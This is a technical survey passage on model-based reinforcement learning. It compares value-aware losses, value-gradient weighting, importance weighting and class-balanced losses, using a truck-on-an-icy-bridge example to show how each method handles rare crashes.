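*Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Cater and colleagues, 2018) studies an intermediate case, in which values can change only gradually from one state to the next. Minimizing the value-aware loss is then equivalent to minimizing the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the model's probability must be moved to match the true distribution. Suppose the state is just the truck's speed, 40 km/h after a safe crossing and 0 after a crash. Correcting the crash error requires moving 0.0009 of the probability by 40 km/h, which gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.036 km/h. Misjudging the speed of every safe crossing by 0.036 km/h gives almost the same distance, so the loss penalizes this trivial error about as heavily as the fatal error about crashes.

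*Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* (Farahmand, 2018) relates the worst-case loss to likelihood by showing that the worst value error is at most √(2 × likelihood loss) times the largest possible value. In the bridge example, this bound is about 530, while the worst case is 18 and the actual error is 9. A model with a good enough likelihood gives accurate values, but the bound is very loose.

The worst-case loss is also hard to minimize, because each training step has to search F for the worst value function. Farahmand and colleagues derived a gradient for value functions that are weighted sums of fixed features, but the search is difficult when the value functions are neural networks.

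### Using the current value estimate

Farahmand's iterative version removes the search. It relies on value iteration, a planning method that starts from a rough value function and repeatedly improves it by looking one step further ahead. To compute the next estimate exactly, the planner needs only the correct expected value of the next state under the current estimate V̂. The agent therefore fits the model by minimizing

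average over i of ( V̂(s′_i) − Σ P̂(s′ | s_i, a_i) V̂(s′) )²,

where s′_i is the recorded next state. It then uses the model to update V̂, refits the model to the new V̂, and repeats.

This is ordinary regression on values, with all the noise of individual outcomes. Even a perfect model of the bridge has an average loss of 99,900, because it predicts −10 and the recorded values are 0 or −10,000. The model that underestimates crashes has a loss of 99,981. That is less than 0.1% higher, the same relative difference as in squared error when crashes counted as 1 and safe crossings as 0. A value-aware loss gives bridge crossings more weight than other transitions, but it doesn't make the crash probability easier to estimate from those crossings.

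Farahmand proved that, as data accumulates, the expected value error approaches the smallest the model class allows, but the bound on the remaining error grows with the square of the largest value. With a largest value of 10,000 and every other factor set to 1, the bound guarantees a loss below 25 only after four million transitions. In practice, about 4,000 crossings reduce the standard error of the estimated crossing cost to 5.

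Another bound covers the quality of the final policy, but it becomes infinite if some sequence of policies could reach states that the training distribution doesn't cover. The 2018 paper is purely theoretical, with experiments left to later work.

### Value equivalence

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines when two models are equally useful to a planner. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if the expected reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state is the same under both, even if the models differ in every other respect.

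A model can be value equivalent to the true dynamics and still predict the wrong outcomes. Suppose a model predicts that every bridge crossing ends safely with a dent that costs 10 to repair. It gives crossings an expected value of −10, which matches the true value, so its value-aware loss is zero and the truck takes the detour. But because the model never predicts a crash, its likelihood is zero, and so is its hazard recall, the share of real hazards that it predicts.

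That model works only for the value function it was fitted to. If the truck takes on cargo that doubles the cost of a crash, the true expected cost of crossing rises to 20, but the model still predicts a dent costing 10. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a related problem as open: training a model only on value targets does nothing to keep it accurate once the agent's policy changes.

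Grimm and colleagues proved that the set of equivalent models shrinks as policies and value functions are added, until only the true model remains. A single value function leaves most of the model undetermined. With 100 states and 4 actions, a full table of transition probabilities has 39,600 free parameters, but matching one value function for every state and action adds only 400 constraints. A small model can therefore use its capacity on the parameters that affect planning.

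They also proved that likelihood training can miss a value-equivalent model even when the model class contains one, as happened with the model that confused bridges with roads. They trained models by both methods on data collected with random actions, then tested the resulting policies in the real environment. The tasks were moving through four rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole. Value-equivalent models did better throughout, especially when model capacity was tightly restricted.

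Grimm and colleagues argue that the same principle explains the success of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. MuZero trains its model to predict rewards, values and policies, with no loss for reconstructing the board or screen. It matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), narrows the requirement to the true value functions of the chosen policies, which brings the theory closer to what MuZero does. MuZero's success is good evidence that value-based training can work at scale, but it doesn't show how well such a model predicts rare events.

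### Value-gradient weighting

The iterative loss often failed with neural networks. *Value Gradient Weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Voelcker, Liao and colleagues, 2022) traced the failures to two causes.

A loss that compares the values of the predicted and recorded states has two problems. First, a value network gives meaningful values only near the states it was trained on, so a model can reduce its loss by predicting an impossible state that happens to have the right value. Second, many different states can share a value, so a model may settle on a prediction far from the recorded state. When the agent updates its value function, the two values no longer match. Training can then get stuck or diverge.

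Voelcker and colleagues wanted a loss that evaluates the value function only at recorded states and has its minimum at the recorded next state. They started with a model that predicts a single next state ŝ′. If ŝ′ is close to the recorded state s′, a first-order expansion gives

V(ŝ′) − V(s′) ≈ Σ_j g_j e_j,

where e_j is the error in coordinate j of the predicted state and g_j is the slope of the value function along that coordinate, measured at s′. Squaring the sum gives an approximate value-aware loss that never evaluates V at the prediction.

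Errors can still cancel. Suppose the value rises by 200 for each meter between the truck and the edge of the bridge, and by 1 for each km/h of speed. A prediction that is 0.1 m too far from the edge and 20 km/h too slow has a value error of 200 × 0.1 − 1 × 20 = 0, so it would count as perfect.

To prevent this, Voelcker and colleagues used the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the square of a sum of n terms is at most n times the sum of their squares. They minimize that upper bound, which apart from the constant n is

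Σ_i Σ_j g_ij² (ŝ′_ij − s′_ij)²,

summed over transitions i and coordinates j. This is squared error with a separate weight for every coordinate of every transition. In the example, an error of one meter counts 40,000 times as much as an error of one km/h, and the two can no longer cancel. As long as no slope is exactly zero, the only prediction with zero loss is the recorded state.

The weight depends on the value function's slope at the state that followed, so it varies with the outcome and can bias the prediction. If the value function is ten times as steep at the crashed state as at the safe one, crashes get 100 times the weight, and the predicted speed after crossing falls to 36.4 km/h, as in the earlier example. If the value function is flat at the crashed state, perhaps because the exact position of a wrecked truck doesn't affect its value, crashes get no weight. The model then predicts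 40 km/h, as if no truck ever crashed. The method's derivation assumes nearly deterministic transitions, and Voelcker and colleagues say it would need revisiting where randomness matters.

### How well value-gradient weighting works

The main tests used the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must move forward without falling. The agent trained its policy on short rollouts from a set of neural networks, and the methods differed only in the loss used to train those networks. Each result comes from 16 runs.

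| Hopper test | Likelihood training | Value-gradient weighting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full-size networks (4 layers of 200 units) | Reward of about 3,200 | About the same |
| Smallest networks (2 layers of 64 units) | Could not keep the robot upright | Almost full performance |
| 5 distracting state dimensions | Close to full performance | Close to full performance |
| 15 distracting dimensions | Much lower reward | Significantly higher than likelihood training |
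| 20 distracting dimensions | Not consistently stable | Not consistently stable |

The distracting dimensions changed erratically and had no effect on reward. Likelihood training used model capacity to predict them. The value function's gradients with respect to these dimensions became small during training, so value-gradient weighting gave errors in them little weight. With 20 distracting dimensions, the agent had too little data to learn which dimensions mattered, and the value function no longer provided useful weights.

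With small networks, part of the value-gradient model's gain over the likelihood baseline came from predicting single states instead of Gaussian distributions. Voelcker and colleagues also trained single-state models on plain squared error, and these did better than the Gaussian models but worse than those trained with value-gradient weighting. With many distractions, plain squared error did not help.

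Results on other simulated robots were weaker. After correcting a bug in the published code, Voelcker and colleagues found that value-gradient weighting matched likelihood training on the half-cheetah and a two-legged walker but was unstable on Ant, a four-legged robot. The value gradients on Ant varied enormously between transitions. Normalizing the networks fixed the instability but made performance on the half-cheetah much worse.

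So weighting errors by their effect on estimated value helps when the model is too small to fit everything in its data, as the theory predicts. A developer with a large enough network and few irrelevant inputs has little reason to expect higher average reward from it.

### Negative results on decision-aware losses

Voelcker and colleagues also tested simpler schemes in their 2022 paper. The iterative value-aware loss could swing up a pendulum only after they added a small amount of ordinary squared error, with a coefficient of 0.01. Even then, it failed to balance a pole on a cart. Weighting each whole transition by the inverse of its value also failed on the pendulum. They cite an earlier negative result by Lovatto and colleagues, a 2020 workshop paper subtitled "When theory does not meet practice".

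*Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports successful experiments and describes them as bridging the gap between theory and practice. But Wei and colleagues found that more recent work on objective mismatch had focused on approaches other than value equivalence.

Some of the failures may have come from the networks rather than the loss. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) found that the iterative loss was stable when the model predicted compressed latent states, as MuZero's does. On difficult simulated humanoid tasks, however, the agent achieved little without an auxiliary loss for predicting the next latent state. The successful version therefore combined value-aware training with ordinary prediction.

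### Bias when the model is probabilistic

The main subject of the 2025 paper is a bias that arises when a probabilistic model estimates expected value by sampling. Suppose the agent draws one next state ŝ′ from the model and compares its value with that of the recorded state s′. The expected loss is

E[(V(ŝ′) − V(s′))²] = (E_model[V] − E_true[V])² + Var_model[V] + Var_true[V].

The first term is the intended value-aware loss, and the last term doesn't depend on the model. The middle term penalizes the model for predicting outcomes with different values, even if the values of the real outcomes vary in the same way. Voelcker and colleagues call such a loss uncalibrated, because a model that minimizes it can have the wrong expected value.

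For rare crashes the effect is severe. Dividing the loss by 10,000² and dropping constants leaves

(q − p)² + q(1 − q) = p² + (1 − 2p)q.

For any p below one half, this is smallest at q = 0, so the best model under the sampled loss predicts that the truck never crashes.

Averaging the values of k samples divides the variance penalty by k. The best crash probability is then still zero for any k up to 1/(2p), which is 500 for the bridge. Above that it is

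q = (2kp − 1) / (2(k − 1)).

With 1,000 samples for every transition, the model still predicts only about 1 crash in 2,000, which is the break-even point for the detour. The agent needs more samples when the true probability is smaller.

Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by estimating the variance penalty from the model's own samples and subtracting it. This requires at least two samples per transition. On average, the correction restores the intended loss, so the best fit is again q = p, but it is noisy for very rare events. With two samples and a crash probability of 1 in 1,000, about 998 evaluations in 1,000 contain no crash and give a correction of zero. If the model outputs an explicit crash probability, the agent can multiply that probability by the crash's value instead of sampling.

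A model that predicts a single next state has no variance to penalize. Voelcker and colleagues proved that, under continuity conditions, such a model can match the expected value exactly even in a random environment, by predicting a state whose value equals the average, such as the dent, with its value of −10. The auxiliary loss can move the prediction away from that state because it trains the model to predict the average latent state, and the value of an average state equals the average value only if the value function is linear. For example, the average speed after a bridge crossing is 39.96 km/h. If the value function gives every speed above 30 km/h a value of 0, the predicted state has a value of 0 instead of −10, which leaves out the risk of crossing.

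MuZero's loss causes another problem with probabilistic models, because the agent also uses it to train the value function. Suppose a perfect model samples a crash on a crossing where the real truck gets across. Training then moves the value of the crashed state toward the value of the safe one. The sampled and recorded outcomes are independent, so if this were the only training signal, both states would end up with a value of −10, even though crashing is worse than crossing safely. Correcting for variance doesn't solve this, so Voelcker and colleagues recommend the corrected loss for the model and a separate, standard loss for the value function.

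They tested the correction on 1,000 small, randomly generated environments, using models with too little capacity to represent the transitions exactly. The corrected loss reliably gave the lowest error in predicted value, except in nearly deterministic environments. They also ran seven simulated control tasks with humanoid and dog bodies. On the humanoid, the correction clearly improved the MuZero-style loss but made less difference to the iterative one. The correction mattered less on the dog, where probabilistic models still outperformed single-state models.

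### What happens with rare hazards

The weight on a crash depends on how accurately the agent estimates value. In the two-outcome formula, the weight grows with the square of the value gap, so valuing a crashed truck at −10 instead of −10,000 reduces the weight by a factor of a million. If the agent gives crashed and safe trucks the same value, crashes have no weight. A value network trained on 10,000 crossings with only 10 crashes could easily give the two similar values.

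The error can also sustain itself. If the model predicts too few crashes, an agent that trains its value function on model rollouts encounters few of them, and its value estimates then put little weight on correcting the model. Voelcker and colleagues ran into a general form of this problem in their 2022 experiments. In response, they trained the value function only on real transitions at first, then gradually raised the share of model-generated ones to 95% over the first 40,000 real steps. Keeping some real data would also help with crashes, if that data includes any.

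Whether value-aware weighting helps also depends on where the agent records the penalty for a crash. The losses here weight errors in the value of the next state, while the 2022 experiments used ordinary regression to learn the reward for the transition itself. If the simulator applies the 10,000 penalty immediately and then resets the truck, the penalty never enters the next state's value, so the value-aware weight doesn't reflect it. For the weighting to help, a developer would have to include the penalty in the value of the crashed state or apply the value-aware loss to reward and value together.

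Value gradients have a further weakness at cliffs, where a small change in state causes a large change in value. PAIR's *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a plain-language account of the method from its authors' lab, gives this sensitivity as a reason to weight errors by value. But a gradient only describes how value changes very close to the recorded state. Suppose the truck's value is 0 anywhere on the bridge and −10,000 beyond the edge. For a truck recorded half a meter from the edge, the gradient is zero, so the gradient-weighted loss is zero even if the model predicts a position 0.6 m too far toward the edge, which would put the truck in the river. The original value-aware loss would include the full difference of 10,000.

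A neural network usually turns a cliff in the value function into a steep slope, so recorded states very close to the edge get large weights. The extreme gradients there can destabilize training, so Voelcker and colleagues clipped the length of every gradient at the 95th percentile. If crashes and near-crashes make up less than 5% of the data, clipping is most likely to reduce the weights of those transitions. Because the loss squares the gradient, clipping one that is 100 times the threshold reduces its weight by a factor of 10,000. In their tests, adding a second-order term for the curvature of the value function made performance worse, although it might have been expected to help at cliffs.

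None of these experiments measured hazards separately. Grimm and colleagues reported the performance of the resulting policies, and Voelcker and colleagues reported reward and errors in predicted value in both of their papers. The closest test was whether the Hopper stayed upright, but an untrained Hopper falls constantly, so falls are not rare in its data. No result shows whether a value-aware model predicts a one-in-a-thousand crash more accurately than a likelihood-trained one, or how many false alarms it raises.

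## Importance weights for the policy's states and for rare events

An importance weight is the ratio of an event's probability under the distribution a developer cares about to its probability under the distribution the data came from. It corrects for how often the event appears in the data, whereas a value-aware loss weights a prediction error by its consequences.

When older policies collected the training data, developers can use importance weights to fit the dynamics model to the states that the current policy will visit. This tends to reduce the influence of crashes, because a good policy rarely goes near them. Importance weights also let an agent learn from a simulator that produces crashes far more often than the real world does, without overestimating their probability.

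### The density ratio

Let d_π(s, a) be the share of steps in which policy π takes action a in state s, with later steps discounted by γ. Let d_D(s, a) be the share of the buffer that records the same state and action. The weight is the density ratio

w(s, a) = d_π(s, a) / d_D(s, a).

If bridge crossings make up 10% of the buffer but only 1% of the current policy's steps, each recorded crossing gets a weight of 0.1. The weight depends on the input, so in a model with limited capacity it shifts errors to places the policy seldom goes.

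Density-ratio weighting has good theoretical support. The weighted loss is the loss on the current policy's own visits, so the simulation lemma's guarantee no longer needs its term for the gap between that policy and the one that collected the data.

But the agent has little or no data from its current policy, so the ratio is hard to estimate. One method multiplies the ratios of action probabilities along each recorded trajectory. Suppose the old policy turned left or right at random and the new one always turns left. Each left turn contributes a factor of 2 and each right turn a factor of 0, so after ten turns only 1 trajectory in 1,024 has a nonzero weight, and that weight is 1,024. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the variance of these weights as growing exponentially with trajectory length and conclude that this limits how much the weights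 can reliably improve a policy on long tasks.

Gelada and Bellemare (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning by Bootstrapping the Covariate Shift*, found that multiplying an agent's loss by estimated ratios hurt performance, probably because the gradients became noisier. They instead sampled transitions from the replay buffer in proportion to their estimated ratios.

### Weighting by room for improvement

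D'Oro, Metelli and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-Aware Model-based Policy Search*, add a second consideration. Their agent improves its policy by following the policy gradient, the direction in parameter space that raises expected reward fastest. They bound the error that the model introduces into this gradient, and derive from the bound a loss weight for step t of a recorded trajectory:

γ^t × ∏ [π(a_l | s_l) / π_b(a_l | s_l)] × Σ ‖∇ log π(a_l | s_l)‖,

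where the product and the sum run over steps l = 0 to t and π_b is the policy that collected the data. The first factor discounts later steps, and the second is the product of action ratios. The third is large for trajectories on which a small change in the policy's parameters would greatly change its action probabilities.

The weights were tested on a 5-by-5 grid where every movement is reversed in the lower half. The model saw only the agent's action, not its position, so it could predict movement correctly in only one half. The policy was already fixed in the lower half, so the weights made the model fit the upper half, where the policy could still improve. The agent earned more reward than one whose model was trained by maximum likelihood, at every amount of data tried.

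The method also performed best on a simulated swimmer and on minigolf. Minigolf is one of the few tests here with something like a hazard, because a stroke carries a penalty of 1 but overshooting the hole carries a penalty of 100 and ends the game. D'Oro and colleagues report only average reward, not how well the model predicted overshooting.

### Estimating the ratio from simulated or logged data

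An agent can avoid the product of action ratios by running its policy in the learned model. Hishinuma and Senda (2021), in *Weighted model estimation for offline model-based reinforcement learning*, simulate transitions this way and train a logistic regression to distinguish them from logged ones. With equal numbers of each, if the classifier gives a transition probability c of being simulated, its estimated ratio is c / (1 − c). They refit the model using these ratios as weights, then repeat the process from the simulation step.

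Hishinuma and Senda replace the policy's real future visits with those the model predicts, and prove that the resulting weighted loss still bounds the error in the policy's predicted reward. Their full algorithm also accounts for how the weights change with the model, which requires an extra value function for every model parameter. For large networks, they use a simpler version that isn't guaranteed to converge.

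On a pendulum task, a very small network was fitted to data from random behavior, then used to predict the total reward of a controller that swings the pendulum upright. The true total was −15.7. The unweighted model predicted −80.7 because it never predicted a successful swing, while the weighted model predicted −17.8.

Results on twelve larger robot data sets were mixed. Hishinuma and Senda raised each weight to the power 0.2 so that the weights varied less. On one data set for a two-legged walker, weighting increased the score from 59.5 to 108.2. The unweighted model was inaccurate about the first movement, and the robot fell in two of five runs with that model. On another data set for the same walker, weighting lowered the score from 81.7 to 60.7, and the agent with the weighted model fell in two of five runs.

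The density ratio can also come from logged data alone. A policy reaches a state either by starting there or by arriving from another state it visits, so the ratio obeys a recursive equation similar to a value function's. *A Unified Framework for Alternating Offline Model Training and Policy Learning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) solves this equation by repeated approximation. Its method averaged 83.8 over sixteen data sets, compared with 44.2 for Hishinuma and Senda's, but the averages were close on the nine locomotion data sets, at 76 and 78. The advantage came from the maze and robot-hand tasks, where long simulated rollouts were probably too inaccurate to give useful weights.

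Yang and colleagues also trained their model without weights, which lowered average scores in all three groups of tasks. The choice of estimator mattered too. With GenDICE, an existing estimator, most of the weights on one walker data set were close to zero at first.

*Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is about calibrating estimated ratios, and *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) combines adaptive weights with a value-aware loss.

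### Weighting old policies by their similarity to the new one

An agent that keeps collecting data has far more transitions from earlier policies than from its current one. *Live in the Moment* (Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2022) found that a standard model, even when trained until it converged, predicted the current policy's transitions less accurately than transitions across the whole buffer.

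They compare the action probabilities of each old policy with those of the current one over the states in the buffer, and sample an old policy's data in inverse proportion to the average difference. This avoids estimating state frequencies. The current policy always gets the largest weight. They also tried a simpler rule that gives older data less weight. The table gives the rewards on three simulated robots. For the age rule, it shows the best result among four decay rates.

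| Robot | No weights | Weights by age | Weights by policy similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 3,126 | 3,383 | 3,641 |
| Two-legged walker | 4,366 | 4,643 | 5,304 |
| Humanoid | 4,148 | 5,198 | 5,885 |

Weighting data by age alone, so that recent data counts more, produced between 30% and 60% of the gain. Wei and colleagues report that a 2023 successor, Transition Occupancy Matching, learned faster and reached higher rewards by estimating which recorded transitions resemble those the current policy would produce.

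### One objective for the model and the policy

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, train the model and the policy on the same objective, a lower bound on the logarithm of the expected return (the total discounted reward). For a single decision with return R, a simplified form of the bound is the average, over outcomes sampled from the model, of

log R + log(p / q),

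where p is the true probability of the outcome and q the model's. The second term penalizes the policy for relying on outcomes that the model predicts too often. Since p is unknown, a classifier that distinguishes real transitions from the model's supplies the ratio.

The model that maximizes this bound is optimistic by design. It gives each outcome a probability proportional to its true probability times its return (p × R), so it underestimates the probability of low-return outcomes. The returns must be positive, so in the icy bridge example we add 10,001 to each. A safe crossing then has a return of 10,001, the detour 9,996 and a crash 1. The optimal model puts the crash probability at about 1 in 10 million instead of the true 1 in 1,000.

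The ratio term exactly compensates for this. Crossing then scores log 9,991, the logarithm of its true expected return, and the detour scores log 9,996, so the truck takes the detour. Without the term, the model predicts a return of almost 10,001 for crossing, and the truck crosses.

Eysenbach and colleagues also found that the ratio term was needed on a small grid. Without it, an agent whose model blurred the obstacles tried to go through a wall. On continuous robot tasks, however, the term discouraged exploration and hurt performance, so their practical version drops it from the policy's reward but keeps the optimistic model. This version performed about as well as a standard likelihood-based method on three locomotion tasks and better on four manipulation tasks. On the half-cheetah, the learned model made the robot more likely to stay upright after tripping. This error may speed up learning,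 but it is harmful in a model used to predict falls.

Haghgoo and colleagues' return-weighted likelihood (2021) has a similar effect, since crashes have the lowest returns and so get the lowest weights. According to Wei and colleagues, importance weights in the policy's objective were crucial to its success in simulated driving. *Mitigating Distribution Shift in Model-based Offline RL via Shifts-aware Reward Learning* (2024) keeps the model-error term for offline learning and adds a second term for the difference between the current policy and the one that collected the data.

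### How visitation weights can hide a hazard

A policy that avoids danger generates little data about it, and visitation weights reduce the influence of any older data. D'Oro and colleagues state the underlying assumption that accurate dynamics for regions "rarely reached by the current policy" are not useful. The assumption holds for estimating how well the current policy performs, but it has the same flaw as distance weighting because the agent also needs accurate predictions for the places it avoids.

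In the earlier example, the model must give bridges and wide roads the same skid probability, although trucks skid 1 time in 1,000 on bridges and 1 time in 10,000 on roads, where skids are harmless. Suppose now that half the recorded stretches are bridges and half are roads. The unweighted model fits a skid probability of 0.00055 and predicts a cost of 5.5 for crossing the bridge, so the truck takes the detour, which costs 5.

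The detour consists only of roads, so the density ratio is 0 for bridges and 2 for roads, and the refitted skid probability is 0.0001. The predicted cost of crossing falls to 1, and the truck goes onto the ice. If half the stretches on the direct route are bridges, the next round of weights restores the estimate of 0.00055, and the truck returns to the detour. The cycle then repeats, because the bridge data get zero weight whenever the policy avoids bridges.

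Small weights are safer for a model that can distinguish bridges from roads, because they don't change its best fit. But a weight of zero removes the evidence, and very small weights further slow the already slow learning of the crash probability.

Some of the methods partly protect rare actions from being underweighted. In D'Oro and colleagues' scheme, the gradient factor can offset an action's rarity. Suppose the old policy crossed half the time, the new one crosses 1% of the time, and this choice comes first in each trajectory. The action ratios are then 0.02 for crossing and 1.98 for the detour. If the policy has one adjustable number, the log-odds of crossing, the gradient sizes are 0.99 and 0.01. Both products are 0.0198, so crossings keep as much weight as detours. As the policy becomes more certain, though, both products shrink toward zero and other decisions dominate the model's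 training.

Hishinuma and Senda's exponent also limits the damage. An exponent of 0.2 turns ratios of 0.02 and 1.98 into 0.46 and 1.15. In the shared-skid model, the predicted crossing cost is then 3.6, which is much better than the 1.1 from the full weights but still low enough that the truck would cross. Hishinuma and Senda also subtract a penalty from the policy's reward where the model predicts poorly. This can keep an agent out of unfamiliar states, but the penalty would barely change here, because underestimating the crash probability tenfold raises the model's loss by only 0.0014 nats.

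Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues come closest to acknowledging the problem when they warn that their model may not generalize well and may perform poorly on tasks that require exploration. Neither they nor the other groups tested whether a policy relearned a danger after its model had forgotten it. Wei and colleagues' summary of this family of methods lists weights for higher return, closeness to the current policy or potential for improvement, but none for what a policy has to avoid.

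For an agent that plans, a better target for the weights would be the states in all the rollouts it compares, including the ones it rejects. The planner queries the model about the bridge on every trip, even if the truck never crosses it. Weights based on those queries would keep the bridge data from being discounted in training, but none of these papers tries them.

### Sampling rare events more often

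Simulators allow a more direct approach. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, consider events such as a failed network link or a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. These occur with a small probability ε that can depend on the state but not on the agent's action. The next state then has the distribution

(1 − ε) f(s′ | s, a) + ε g(s′ | s),

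where f describes normal operation and g describes the rare event. The developer raises ε to a larger value ε̂ in the simulator and leaves f and g alone. Each rare event gets the weight ε / ε̂, and each normal transition gets (1 − ε) / (1 − ε̂).

For a truck already on the bridge, raising the crash rate from 0.001 to 0.1 gives weights of 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01 for a crash and 0.999 / 0.9 = 1.11 for a safe crossing. The weighted crash frequency is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, which matches the original rate. Unlike uncorrected outcome weights, this scheme leaves the fitted probability unbiased.

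Simulating crashes more often than they naturally occur makes the weighted estimate of crash probability more precise. If the simulator produces crashes at rate r, the estimate's relative standard error after n crossings is √((1 − r) / (rn)). With 10,000 crossings, this error is about 32% at the natural rate and 3% at a rate of 0.1. Reaching 3% at the natural rate would take about 1.1 million crossings.

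| Crash rate in the simulator | Weight on a crash | Weight on a safe crossing | Relative error of the crash probability | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 (natural) | 1 | 1 | 32% | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.01 | 10% | about 9,900 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.11 | 3% | about 9,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 2.00 | 1% | about 5,000 |

Ordinary predictions get only slightly worse. At a rate of 0.1, the effective sample size is still about 9,000, whereas multiplying the loss of 10 natural crashes by 100 reduced it to about 1,100.

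In Frank and colleagues' method, however, the developer must already know the true rate ε to calculate the weights. The agent learns more precisely how the event affects the value of each state. The gain in the table applies to an unknown crash probability if the developer controls a cause of crashes instead of the crashes themselves. Suppose ice forms on 1 crossing in 500 and half of the icy crossings end in a crash. The developer knows the first rate but not the second. Raising the ice rate to 1 in 5 raises the crash rate to 0.1. Icy crossings get a weight of 0.01, and the error in the estimated crash probability again falls to 3%.

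Correcting the weights makes the loss equal, on average, to ordinary likelihood at real frequencies, so a dynamics model with too little capacity will still fit crashes poorly. The developer can avoid this by training one model of f on normal transitions and another of g on rare events, then combining them with the known ε. The model of g would then have 1,000 examples instead of 10 and wouldn't share capacity with normal driving.

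### Choosing what to oversample

Frank and colleagues adjust the event rate during learning. Let T be the contribution of rare events to a state's value and U the contribution of normal transitions. Their algorithm estimates both and sets

ε̂ = |T| / (|T| + |U|).

Suppose a safe crossing uses fuel costing 10. Crashes contribute 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 to the expected cost, and safe crossings contribute 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. The algorithm therefore makes about half of all simulated crossings end in a crash. A crash, weighted by 0.002, counts as a cost of 20, and a safe crossing, weighted by 1.998, counts as 19.98. Every sample is almost equal to the true expected cost of 19.99, so the estimate has almost no variance. In practice the outcomes of crashes differ, and a single adjustable rate can't remove that variation. In tests on random decision problems and a large network-planning task, the method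 compared well with ordinary value learning.

*OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) doesn't require the developer to know which events matter. It needs a simulator with adjustable conditions, such as wind or friction, and alternates between two updates. One improves the policy with importance-weighted gradients, and the other changes the distribution of simulated conditions to reduce the variance of those gradients. For example, if strong winds crash a helicopter and so have a large effect on the gradient, the method simulates them more often. The weights keep the gradient unbiased, so a poor choice of conditions slows learning but doesn't change the objective. In tests on variants of a standard car-control task and on a simulated robot arm, the method learned better and faster than an ordinary policy-gradient method.

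Ciosek and Whiteson weight whole trajectories by the product of the ratios at each step, which can make the weights explode again. If the simulator raises the crash rate to 0.1 on each of 100 successive crossings, fewer than 3 trips in 100,000 finish without a crash, and each of those has a weight of about 34,000. The simulated crash rate therefore has to be lower for longer trips. Frank and colleagues can largely avoid exploding weights by updating values one step at a time.

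Both methods train policies or values, not dynamics models, but a planner could use the same technique in its own rollouts. If a model correctly puts the probability of a crash at 1 in 1,000, a planner that samples 100 crossings has only about a 10% chance of sampling a crash. If the planner samples crashes with probability 0.1 instead, it is almost certain to sample at least one, and weighting each crash by 0.01 corrects for the oversampling. This reduces the planner's sampling error but can't correct a wrong probability in the model.

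### Why a fixed log is not enough

The estimate becomes more precise because it uses about 1,000 separate crashes instead of 10. With a fixed log of 10,000 crossings, drawing the 10 crashes a hundred times as often and giving each draw a weight of 0.01 only reproduces the original estimate, which still has an error of 32%.

A larger archive can partly take the place of a simulator. If a trucking company has records of a million crossings but can process only 10,000 in detail, it can select all of the roughly 1,000 crashes and 9,000 of the safe crossings, then apply the same weights. This design, which King and Zeng recommended for studying wars, works because the additional crashes really happened.

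If the additional crashes come from a simulator, they also have to resemble real ones. Importance weights correct how often a simulated truck slides off the bridge, but not errors in how the simulator models the slide.

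## Class-balanced and focal losses for rare events

A developer who can't simulate extra crashes can still change how much the recorded ones count in the training loss. Two methods for this are standard in image classification. Inverse-frequency weighting gives each class a weight inversely proportional to its frequency. Focal loss shrinks the contribution of examples that the model already predicts confidently and correctly. Both suit the parts of a dynamics model that work as classifiers, but their weights depend on the outcome, so they make the model overestimate the probability of rare events.

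### The classifiers inside a dynamics model

Many recent dynamics models follow the design of Dreamer, an agent that trains its policy on rollouts in a compressed latent state. Several small networks, called heads, make predictions from this state. One head classifies whether the episode continues. Another predicts the reward, often as a probability distribution over a set of possible values, so it is also a classifier. Constrained versions of Dreamer add a head that predicts the cost of unsafe steps, and a robot's model may need one that predicts contact.

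If 1 step in 1,000 ends in a crash, a head that always predicts "nothing happens" is right 99.9% of the time, but its hazard recall is zero. Such a head also differs little in likelihood from a useful one. An untrained head that puts the crash probability at 50% has a loss of 0.693 nats per step, while a head that puts it at 0.1% in every state has an average loss of 0.0079. The constant 0.1% prediction therefore achieves almost 99% of a perfect predictor's improvement over the untrained head, even though it contains no information about which steps are dangerous.

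In *CyberWorld*, Masukawa, Yun and colleagues (2026) encountered the same problem with a Dreamer-style model of a computer network under attack. Most attributes of a computer stay the same from one step to the next, so a model trained with an unweighted loss can do well largely by predicting no change.

Dreamer's design limits how much weighting a prediction head's loss can help. During training, the head's input is usually a latent state that already includes information from the current observation. In a rollout there is no observation, so the input is a latent state the model predicted. A heavier loss on crashes therefore trains the head to recognize a crash that has already been observed. Predicting a crash in advance depends on the latent predictions, which are trained by a separate, unweighted loss. The head's loss also affects what the latent state encodes, so the weights may still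 help indirectly.

### Inverse-frequency weighting

If 1 in 1,000 steps is a crash, inverse-frequency weighting makes each crash count 999 times as much as a safe step. This fully balances the classes, so the fitted crash probability is 50% where the true risk is the average 0.1%, and 91% where the true risk is 1%.

A milder version divides by the square root of the frequency. Each crash then counts about 32 times as much as a safe step, and the prediction for a situation of average risk is 3.1%. The odds correction works for both versions.

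### How focal loss works

Inverse-frequency weighting gives every example of a class the same weight. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, wanted a loss that also distinguishes easy examples from hard ones. Their object detectors check about 100,000 locations in an image, only a few of which contain an object. Most of the others are easy to classify as background, but their small losses add up.

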